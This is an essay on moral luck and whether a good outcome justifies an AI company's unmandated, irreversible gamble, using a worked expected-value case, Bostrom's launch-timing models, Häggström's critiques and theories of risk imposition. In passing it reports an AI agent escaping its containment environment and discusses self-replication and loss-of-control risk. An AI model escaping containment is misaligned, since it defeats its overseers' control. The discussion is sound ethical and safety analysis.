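# Moral luck and irreversible gambles taken without a mandate: does a good outcome justify them?

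## Gambles taken without a mandate, and what there is to judge

Moral luck is a problem in moral philosophy that arises because people judge one another for what they do, which usually depends in part on chance. A moral judgment that looks correct can therefore rest on things the person had no control over. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. If a child runs into the road, the driver has a death to answer for instead of a small neglect, even though the neglect is the same in both cases. Luck can also favor the person who acts, as when someone takes a large risk with other people's futures without asking them and it turns out well. Whether the good outcome then justifies the gamble is an old question about revolutions and wars. It now applies to artificial intelligence because a few companies are building systems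 that could change everybody's life, and nobody outside those companies chose them for the task.

In November 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that it made him "deeply uncomfortable" for a few companies and a few people to be making the decisions about AI. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports the exchange and Amodei's proposed remedy, "responsible and thoughtful regulation". At the time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the US Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, and the companies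 largely policed themselves.

A year later, on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the subject in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work. They treat human control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it outstrips people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes their two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold of capability.

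Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure for the limits. They do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories keep to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. They think society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, so they accept that the decision is not theirs alone, but they name no body that could make it. Laboratories could not settle the matter by agreement among themselves, because no laboratory can give another authority over the rest of the world.

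A mandate is authority to decide, given beforehand by the people affected or by a body entitled to act for them. Amodei said he lacked one, at least in its electoral form. A vote of all those affected would confer a mandate, and so might a decision by a legislature or a treaty between governments. Shareholders and directors can authorise a company to spend its own money, but not to settle matters for people who have no stake in it and no seat on its board. Gratitude after the event doesn't supply a mandate either, because it comes from people who already know how things went.

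An irreversible gamble is a risky choice whose results, good or bad, nobody can later undo. The term covers permanent successes as well as permanent disasters, because if an arrangement works tolerably and nobody can change it, people have lost whatever else they might have chosen.

Most of what AI companies do today lacks a public mandate but is not an irreversible gamble in this sense. A company can withdraw a model or stop training one. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can pause like this only while the decision is still open. The harder case is when a company without a mandate does something it cannot undo.

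### The worked case

In an invented example, a leading AI company can permanently settle who controls advanced AI. It can act now, alone, or wait while governments and companies negotiate an agreement. The company asks nobody, and it estimates that acting has an 80% chance of a good result and a 20% chance of permanent disaster. Waiting has a small chance of an outcome better than the company's arrangement, a larger chance of one somewhat worse, and the same 20% chance of disaster.

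| Choice | Result | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone now | Good | 80% | 100 |
| Act alone now | Permanent disaster | 20% | 0 |
| Wait for a negotiated agreement | Excellent | 20% | 120 |
| Wait for a negotiated agreement | Decent | 60% | 80 |
| Wait for a negotiated agreement | Disaster | 20% | 0 |

The values stand for how well things go in the long run for everyone the choice affects. Disaster is 0, a decent agreement is 80, and the good result the company is aiming at is 100. The company acts, and the result is good.

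With these numbers, disaster is equally likely whether the company acts or waits, so the company cannot defend acting as safer, and its critics cannot condemn it as more dangerous. By acting, the company replaced a range of tolerable futures, some better and some worse than the one it chose, with that single future. It also took the choice away from everyone else, which the table does not account for.

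In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to pictures of this kind, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, including how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing inside, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. This is a fair correction to anyone who talks about the odds as if they were a fact of nature, but it is compatible with the worked case. The 20% is the risk that remains on the day of the choice, after the company has taken whatever care it is going to take. Amodei grants that nobody can reduce the risk to precisely zero. If the step is irreversible, taking it is still a gamble, however conscientiously the company reduced the risk.

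The objection is stronger against the list of options. A real company might be able to spend another year on safety work and then act alone at a lower risk. If so, comparing only acting now with waiting for an agreement would leave out the choice it ought to have made. The worked case has only those two options, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes the case less realistic.

### Four questions inside one

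Once the good result is in, someone will ask whether the company was justified. The word "justified" covers at least four different questions:

- Is the result good?
- Was the decision right?
- Is the decider to blame, or to be praised?
- Should the arrangement now be kept?

A smaller case shows how the answers can differ. The treasurer of a village hall takes the money for a new roof and, without telling the committee, bets it on a horse with an even chance of winning. The horse wins, and the hall gets a better roof than it could have afforded. The result is good, and hardly anyone would propose removing the roof. But the decision was still wrong, because the treasurer risked other people's money on a bet that was as likely to lose as to win, and the treasurer is to blame for it.

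Changing a detail of the story can change one answer without changing the others. Suppose a colleague had shown the treasurer forged minutes in which the members voted for the bet. The bet would still be foolish and unauthorised, but much of the blame would pass to the forger. Or suppose it comes out later that someone had fixed the race. The hall still has the same roof, but the committee may now owe the bookmaker the money.

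Philosophers keep most of these judgments apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) separates judgments of states of affairs as good or bad, judgments of actions as right or wrong, and judgments of responsibility, blame and praise. It adds judgments of character, which in the worked case fit most naturally with the question about the decider. Nagel similarly says that blaming someone is more than calling it bad that the action happened. The question about keeping the arrangement is different because it concerns a new choice, which other people face later and with other options.

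In the worked case, only the question about the result is settled, because the value is stipulated to be 100. Judging the decision requires the table and a view on how much it matters that the company asked nobody. Judging the company's leaders requires facts that are not in the table, such as whether they arrived at the 80% by honest work or wishful thinking, and whether they acted out of fear for the world or a taste for power. The question of whether to keep the arrangement is narrower because the arrangement is permanent. Nobody can go back to the position before the choice, but people living under the arrangement can still decide whether to support it, press for changes in how its controllers use it, or refuse to cooperate.

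People arguing about AI companies easily confuse these questions. In the same essay Amodei looks back over Anthropic's six years, admits to many mistakes, and concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". Good results, if the record shows them, don't by themselves establish that the strategy was right when the founders adopted it, that they deserve credit for how it went, or that the company should carry on in the same way. Amodei does not rely on results alone. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that other companies have copied its practices after losing recruits to it. The sacrifices bear on how much praise its leaders deserve, and the copying bears on whether the strategy works as they intended. But a reader who accepts the word "validates" has agreed to several claims that need separate support.

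### Moral luck and the control principle

Philosophers have written most about the question of blame and praise, and their difficulty begins with an idea that almost everyone accepts. If a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her as soon as you find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce the control principle, under which we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for was in their control. It follows that if two people differ only in ways neither controlled, we should not judge one more harshly than the other.

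The idea owes much to Kant, who held that a good will keeps its full worth even when it achieves nothing. According to Nagel, Kant would presumably have said that a lucky success cannot vindicate a gamble we would have condemned had it ended badly. In the worked case, that principle would defeat the company's best argument.

But ordinary judgments do not follow the principle. People blame a murderer more than someone who fired the same shot with the same intention and missed because the victim happened to trip. If they are right, then moral luck exists, meaning that a person can be correctly judged, morally, for something that depends significantly on factors outside their control. Bernard Williams and Nagel opened the modern debate with two papers in 1976. Williams asked whether success alone can justify a choice, and Nagel asked whether blame depends on how things turn out. Williams later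 said that he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction in terms.

Nagel described four ways luck enters into moral judgment. Their usual names come partly from later writers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains.

Resultant luck is luck in how one's actions turn out. The truck driver with the neglected brakes has bad resultant luck if a child runs into the road. The company in the worked case had good resultant luck, since by its own estimate the same act had a one in five chance of ending in permanent disaster.

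Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations one has to face. Nagel's example is a man who became an officer in a concentration camp but might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. In the worked case, the company happened to be in the lead when one company could settle the matter alone. A rival with the same ambitions and a weaker model never had that chance, so it has no such act to answer for.

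Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is. Nobody chooses the genes or upbringing that help make them bold or timid, and bolder executives will take gambles that more cautious ones would refuse.

Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. It is essentially the problem of free will. If causes from before the executives were born fixed what they chose, it is hard to see how they had any control over the choice. Some writers think the category is redundant, because constitutive luck already covers what people are and circumstantial luck covers what happens to them.

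Of the four kinds of luck, resultant luck matters most here. Circumstances, character and causal history were in place before the company acted, and would have been the same if the gamble had failed. They may give reasons to doubt that anyone deserves blame for anything, but they give no reason to treat a success differently from a failure. To isolate resultant luck, imagine a second, identical company, with the same evidence, motives and 80% estimate, which takes the same step but gets the disaster, leaving a world worth 0 instead of 100. By the corollary of the control principle, the leaders of the two companies deserve exactly the same blame or praise.

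Many people will find that hard to accept about the company that ruined the world, and perhaps harder about the one that did not. The principle still allows people to call one result better than the other, because that judgment is about the state of the world and not about anyone's merit. Most of the literature applies the principle to responsibility, praise and blame. Whether the result can affect if the decision was right is a separate dispute, which depends first on what the company could have known when it chose.

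## Judging the decision by what was known when it was made

People mean two things when they call a risky decision right. A decision has outcome-relative rightness if it was the best one given the actual facts and how things turned out, and evidence-relative rightness if it was the best one given the evidence available when the person chose. Usually a decision has both or neither, because good evidence tends to lead to good results. Philosophers distinguish the two using cases where they conflict, and the best known is a medical example from Frank Jackson.

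*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes a case in which a doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

Jackson's case has no numbers, so suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, death is worth 0, and drug A is certain to produce a partial cure worth 80. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being worth 100 or 0, so each has an expected value (the average of the possible values, each weighted by its chance) of 50. Jill should therefore prescribe A. If anything, these numbers understate the case for A, since hardly anyone with a minor rash would rate partial relief as low as 80 on this scale.

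Now suppose Jill prescribes B anyway, and it happens to be the cure. She still decided badly, because nothing she knew favoured B over C. John would have good reason to find another doctor, even though she chose the best drug.

### Which kind of rightness a vindication needs

Michael Zimmerman defends the evidence-relative notion and calls his version the Prospective View. It holds that people ought to take the option that is most reasonable for them to choose from the moral point of view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* puts it. His argument concerns conscientious people, who do not deliberately do what they believe to be wrong overall. Jill knows that A is not the best drug, because either B or C is better. If morality required the outcome-relative best, she would know that prescribing A was wrong, and a conscientious doctor would refuse to do it. But a conscientious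 doctor would prescribe A.

*Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains why simpler cases do not make the point. A doctor with a single drug that might help or harm may hold it back because she doesn't know which choice is best. She is playing safe without doing anything she believes to be wrong. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman accepts that conscientious people sometimes have to act without any belief about whether the act is right. Jill does not have this excuse, because she knows for certain that A is second best.

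Mason lists G. E. Moore, Fred Feldman and Julia Driver among the philosophers who defend the outcome-relative notion. Feldman discusses a case with the same structure as Jackson's and holds that the doctor ought to give whichever drug is in fact best. Peter Graham, another defender, replies to Zimmerman that a conscientious person also cares how serious a wrong would be, and may knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one. On this view, Jill can prescribe A while believing that doing so is, strictly speaking, wrong. Zimmerman thinks Graham's view differs from his own only in wording.

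Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument for the outcome-relative notion starts from advice. When people ask a good friend what they ought to do, the friend tries to find out the facts rather than just working out what follows from their existing beliefs. If Jill rang a pharmacist who knew that B was the cure, the pharmacist would tell her that she ought to prescribe B. Jill seems to have been asking about the drugs, not about what she knew. A defender of the evidence-relative notion can reply that the call gives Jill new evidence, which makes B the right choice from then on. That explains what she should do after the call, but it is less clear how it explains what she was asking.

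We can judge the worked case without settling that dispute. A company that claims vindication wants credit for having judged well, which depends on how it used its evidence. Jill could not claim that credit after her lucky choice of B. Mason allows that the outcome-relative notion has its uses, mainly in learning from mistakes. If Jill later learned that blood type determines which drug cures, she could say that B would have been right and choose better next time. But a company that has permanently settled who controls advanced AI will not face that choice again. The good result also doesn't show that the company's choice was right in the outcome-relative sense, because waiting had a one in five chance of turning out better still.

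Evidence-relative rightness needs a standard for the evidence, because otherwise any fanatic's decision could count as right. Mason's own standard is what a reasonable person in the decider's position would believe, what probabilities that person would assign, and how that person would understand the values at stake. The company's 80% estimate, however sincere, therefore counts in its favour only if a reasonable person with the same information would have reached a similar one.

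### What the company's numbers support

Taking the estimates at face value, the calculation is short:

- Acting alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
- Waiting: 0.2 × 120 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 72

Acting has the higher expected value, by eight points. Anyone who accepts the table and thinks nothing outside it matters has to say that the company chose correctly, and would have to say the same if the disaster had happened. Mason notes that avoiding the worst result may sometimes matter more than expected value. That makes no difference here, because the worst result is equally likely whether or not the company acts.

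The company's case depends on the 80% estimate. If the true chance of success is p, acting is worth 100p, which exceeds 72 only when p is above 72%. The case therefore fails if the estimate is more than eight points too high.

Eight points is a small margin given how widely estimates of this risk vary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects AI researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three were answering different questions, so their different assumptions explain part of the spread. Even so, a company that was sure of its own figure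 to within eight points would need to justify that precision.

Dislike of risk narrows the margin. If acting alone is more dangerous than waiting, a cautious judge will want something in return for the extra danger. Economists often represent caution by giving each further gain a smaller value than the one before. For example, a judge who replaced every value in the table with its square root would favour acting only if its chance of success were above about 76%. An error of little more than four percentage points would then be enough to change the answer.

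Acting would still be the better choice if AI were more dangerous than the company thought, but equally dangerous whichever option it took. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% either way, and an excellent agreement remains a third as likely as a decent one. Acting is then worth 60 and waiting 54, because when disaster is avoided, the company's arrangement is worth 100 and the results of waiting average only 90. To show that the company should have waited, critics therefore need to show that acting alone was more dangerous than waiting, not just that the company underestimated the dangers of AI in general. On the same assumption about the agreements, waiting would be as good as acting if delay cut the chance of disaster from 20% to about 11%.

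### The unilateralist's curse

The company's estimate becomes more suspect if other companies could have taken the same step. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and named it the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each takes it if their own estimate favours it, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action happens. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly overestimates the action's value.

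Suppose that acting alone has a 65% chance of success, and that this makes waiting the better choice. Five companies could act, and each makes an honest estimate with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one acts, even if none is reckless or greedy. With ten companies, the chance that at least one acts rises to 65%.

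The 41% figure depends on the companies making their mistakes independently. Their staff read the same papers and move between the same employers, so their errors probably overlap. That overlap lowers the chance that at least one company goes wrong, but it also makes agreement among all the companies less reassuring.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if most of the group would. In the worked case, if four rivals had the same opportunity and declined it, each refusal was evidence against the company's 80% estimate, and a reasonable person would have lowered it. If only the company could act, it did not face the unilateralist's curse that day, but its rivals' beliefs about the risk would still have been worth knowing.

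The arithmetic is also a reason against waiting for an agreement that everybody must sign. If each of five governments has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good treaty, there is again a 41% chance that at least one will. The company could fairly include that risk when estimating what would happen if it waited.

### Bostrom's surgery

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how much danger could be worth accepting to build superintelligence. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery but will die before long without it, and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds. He thinks humanity is in a similar position because disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, and superintelligence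 might cure disease and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 33%.

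The 97% is easy to misuse, because that model's only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait. Safety research reduces the launch risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more expected life than would be lost to the delay. This happens when the launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the highest risk worth accepting drops from 97% to about 19%.

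The same formula gives these waiting times for other assumptions:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

At starting risks of 20% and 50%, an early launch is better when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly, because waiting achieves little in the first case and only a short wait is needed in the second.

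Bostrom then varies how future life is valued. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because the long life after success counts for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately. But an immediate launch is never best in this example if the risk is above 34%, however good later life might be. Giving less weight to extra years in an already long life makes people more cautious and lengthens the waits again.

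A more elaborate model divides the period before launch into phases. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after a dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests with uncertain results, the best launch date depends on those results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

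Bostrom states most of the limits of these results. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. He points out that nobody has full control over the timing, and that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has since said that he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but thinks its implications are worth working out.

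The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient decides whether to risk their own life, while a launch puts everyone at risk at the same time. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early date than the young and comfortable. Using an average life expectancy hides that conflict. He also notes that the risk in his simple model could represent the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable under the model if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, which few people would consider a success.

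Bostrom's timing formula also requires the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats that rate as unknown and asks what a regulator could still promise. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that develops AI at full speed for 18 months has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of it. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8%, but the value of its services to customers over five years falls by 13%.

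The 8% applies only at the lowest research productivity for which the plan can keep the monthly danger under a ceiling and still finish no more than a year late. The scenario also relies on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than on measurements. Gan's result suggests that before acting, a reasonable company would have investigated how much a year's delay would improve safety. In the worked case the answer could decide whether to wait, since waiting is as good as acting immediately if it lowers the risk of disaster to 11%.

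### Häggström's taxi and the Faust parameter

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström starts from a case in which the risk is plainly not worth taking. A family is in a taxi when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The family declines the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

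Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5, and finds three differences. The odds of the jump are known, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The possible benefits and harms are both far larger with AI. And the driver asks the passengers for permission, while Altman has hardly asked the rest of humanity. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

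Bostrom would dispute the point about stakes. Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, whereas in his model success is worth more than 1,300 extra years of life to the average person. Someone who accepts that figure can refuse to jump the bridge and still agree to the operation. The taxi case shows that a 1% risk of death can be far too high when the benefit is small, but not how large a risk a very large benefit would justify.

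Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he won't rest a prohibition on it alone because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous losses. He turns instead to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might also save humanity from other threats. Häggström gives no number for his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

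He also warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If each new model carries a separate 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98^35, or about 49%. With several companies each releasing several models, 35 releases would not take long. Risk also builds up under a monthly limit. Gan calculates that a steady 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. Aaronson's 2% was meant for AI development as a whole, so a company that used all of it on one model would leave nothing for its next model or anyone else's.

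The 20% risk in the worked case is ten times Aaronson's limit. But waiting has the same 20% risk, so the limit rules out both options and cannot help anyone choose between them. A Faust parameter is useful where people could halt development and avoid most of the danger. Where the danger has several sources, the question for each actor is how much their own choice adds to it.

*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom's working paper, objects to what Bostrom measures. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many also care about what happens after they die, which a calculation of their remaining years leaves out. Häggström is guessing about public opinion and cites no survey, but his guess is somewhat persuasive because few people rank extra years of life above everything else, as Bostrom's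 calculation requires.

Häggström is harsher about the paper's narrow scope. He calls the passage in which Bostrom sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by saying they only follow from an assumption. That is not entirely fair, because the paper's subtitle states its restriction to existing people, and philosophers ordinarily work out what follows from a single moral assumption. Häggström is more convincing when he says that people who want to build superintelligence quickly may use the conclusions without mentioning the assumptions. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Consent does not affect the calculations, but it matters a great deal to whether a company may act on them for other people.

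### The Trinity test

Häggström gives an older example of people who risked everything without being sure that it was safe. In the 1940s, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of the physicists thought this very unlikely, and three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, studied the problem more closely and agreed that it was unlikely. But their report, dated 1946, still described further work as "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. The first test explosion, Trinity, had already gone ahead in New Mexico in July 1945.

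Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in outcome-relative terms the test never carried that danger. Whether the decision was right in evidence-relative terms depends on how small a chance the physicists could reasonably have assigned to ignition in July 1945, and on whether the test was worth that risk. Later findings cannot change the answer, just as Jill could not defend herself by saying that B had been the cure all along. In the worked case, too, the company's plan may have been certain to work, and the 20% may have reflected only what its staff did not know. If 20% was a reasonable estimate, their decision should still be judged by it.

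Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that GPT-4 "is probably not yet capable of" doing so and called for further research. It released the model, and no such disaster followed. OpenAI did at least publish its doubts, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret, so the people whose lives depended on the physicists' calculations had no chance to object.

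## Whether imposing the risk without permission was wrong in itself

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the man acted terribly, but philosophers disagree about whether he wronged the stranger, meaning that the stranger in particular has a complaint against him even though no harm followed. If he did, the company in the worked case may have wronged everyone, however well its arrangement turns out.

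The stranger was safe until the man arrived, whereas the company did not add to the danger, because waiting was just as risky. People could complain about the risk or about the company deciding for them, and some theories support only one of these complaints.

### Rights against risk

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), holds that people have rights which others may not override just to produce more good overall. Risk is a problem for this view. If the right not to be killed rules out every action with some chance of killing, nobody may drive a car, but if it rules out only actions that do kill, the man with the revolver did not violate the stranger's rights. Any threshold of probability between these extremes needs a justification, and Nozick could not derive one from the idea of a right.

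Nozick looked to compensation instead. He allows a community to forbid sufficiently dangerous actions, provided it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, a community that stops a man with epilepsy from driving should help pay for his taxis. Nozick doesn't think it is enough to allow dangerous actions and make people pay for the harm they cause, because no payment can make up for some harms, and people who knew that others could injure them for a fee would be afraid even if nobody ever injured them.

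A rule requiring the company to pay for any harm it causes might never cost it anything. If the gamble succeeds, there is no injury to pay for, and if it fails, there may be nobody left to pay or be paid. The point about fear doesn't help much either, because a company that acts in secret frightens nobody. On Nozick's approach, the company owes no compensation if the gamble succeeds, but other people would still have been entitled to stop it beforehand.

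Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that people ordinarily impose risks on each other. Someone who lights a gas stove to make coffee exposes the neighbours to a minute chance of dying in an explosion, and does not need to ask them first. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990) she distinguishes the claim that people have a right against any risk of harm, which the stove example makes hard to believe, from the claim that they have a right against high risks. The company's 20% risk is higher than the revolver's one in six, so if there is a right against high risks, the company infringed it by acting, whatever the result.

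Thomson also distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. You infringe a right when you do something the right-holder has a claim against your doing, and you violate it only if the infringement is also wrong. The company could argue that it infringed people's rights without violating them, since waiting carried the same risk and a lower expected value. But Thomson requires an infringement to do much more good than the harm it does to the right-holder. An eight-point advantage, based on the company's own estimates, is a weak justification for infringing the rights of eight billion people.

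### What each person could reject

Contractualists judge an action by whether someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He compares individuals' objections one at a time and does not add them up, so many small benefits cannot outweigh one person's very serious burden.

Contractualists have to decide whether to assess people's objections by their prospects before the risk is taken or by what eventually happens to them. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) uses an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent disability. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If doctors choose the second, they can expect about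 a thousand deaths, and each child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child left with a disability would have. But before anyone knows who will die, the second vaccine may well be the better choice for every child, and Frick argues that the doctors can justify it to each of them on that basis. Scanlon held in his book that a low probability of harm affects which precautions people must take but doesn't weaken the complaint of whoever is harmed, though he later moved away from this position.

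The distinction matters less in the worked case, where disaster would strike everybody together and nobody would die to make another person safer. If acting improves every person's prospects by eight points, Frick's test counts in the company's favour. But the table gives only averages. Suppose the good result is worth 104 to nine people in ten and only 64 to the tenth, who dislikes the company's arrangement. The average is still 100. If waiting is worth 72 to everyone, acting raises the expected value for each person in the majority by about 11 points and lowers it for each person in the minority by about 21. Acting still has the higher average expected value. A contractualist comparing one person with another would find the minority's objection stronger, and a success that leaves them at 64 does not answer it.

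Scanlon also thinks people have reason to want a say in what happens to them. Choosing for themselves may be the best way to get what they want, and denying them the choice can mark them as less competent than others. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting a principle that allows any company to settle everyone's future when its own figures show an eight-point advantage in doing so. The company's leaders would surely reject the principle if a rival were about to act on it.

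In *Risking and Wronging* (2015), Rahul Kumar applies this kind of reasoning to risks that never lead to harm. He argues that a person who exposes someone to an unjustified risk has already wronged them by failing to give proper weight to their claims. The good outcome cannot remove this wrong. At most, it means the company did not also wrong people by harming them.

### What people lose when nothing happens

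In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy, because imposing a risk takes away safe options. If someone hides traps in a wood where a neighbour walks, the neighbour has fewer safe paths, even if she happens to miss every trap.

His account only partly fits the worked case, because nobody there had a completely safe option to lose. The company permanently deprived people of every future in which they negotiated the terms themselves, including one worth more than its own arrangement.

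Oberdiek's account is harder to apply to a gamble that was never physically dangerous, such as the bet that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. Oberdiek can reply that risk depends on what a reasonable person could know at the time. That explains why the test might have been wrong, but leaves it less clear what anyone lost. Unlike the traps in the neighbour's wood, the danger of ignition existed only relative to what the physicists knew.

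Legal philosophers such as Stephen Perry and Heidi Hurd doubt that merely exposing people to a risk wrongs them. Perry argues that exposure to risk is not itself a harm. Hurd separates culpability, which depends on what someone was prepared to risk, from wrongdoing, which depends on what they do to others. On her approach, the man with the revolver is as culpable as if the gun had fired, but he has not wronged the stranger. Likewise, if the company's gamble turned out well, the public would have no complaint against it, though its leaders would be no less culpable and might deserve severe criticism.

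This seems to me the least convincing verdict when applied to a company that acts for the whole world, because the company not only exposes people to risk but also takes away their chance to take part in a decision about their own lives, whether or not the gamble succeeds. A sceptic about risk can accept that this loss is an actual injury.

### Permission from eight billion people

If deciding for others was part of the wrong, permission might have made the gamble acceptable. The nearest model is informed consent in medicine, where a patient learns the risks of a treatment and can refuse it. Häggström finds this model hard to extend to projects with many bystanders, and draws on a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, nobody can carry out any project that affects many people. If a majority can overrule the rest, the minority cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks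 that should not be called informed consent.

If everyone in the world had a veto, a proposal that only one person in a million opposed would still face 8,000 vetoes. Häggström thinks that rule would have stopped the technological progress behind modern prosperity, so in his reply to Bostrom he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population rather than unanimous agreement. He considers this a reasonable condition for the most momentous step in history.

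Häggström does not think AI companies have anything like this. He expects their plans, even if they succeed, to upend the labour market and transform every part of society, and he regards going ahead without clear democratic consent as an injustice to everyone. That consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held. Candidates in the American midterm elections of November 2026 did campaign on AI, but Americans are only about 4% of the people affected.

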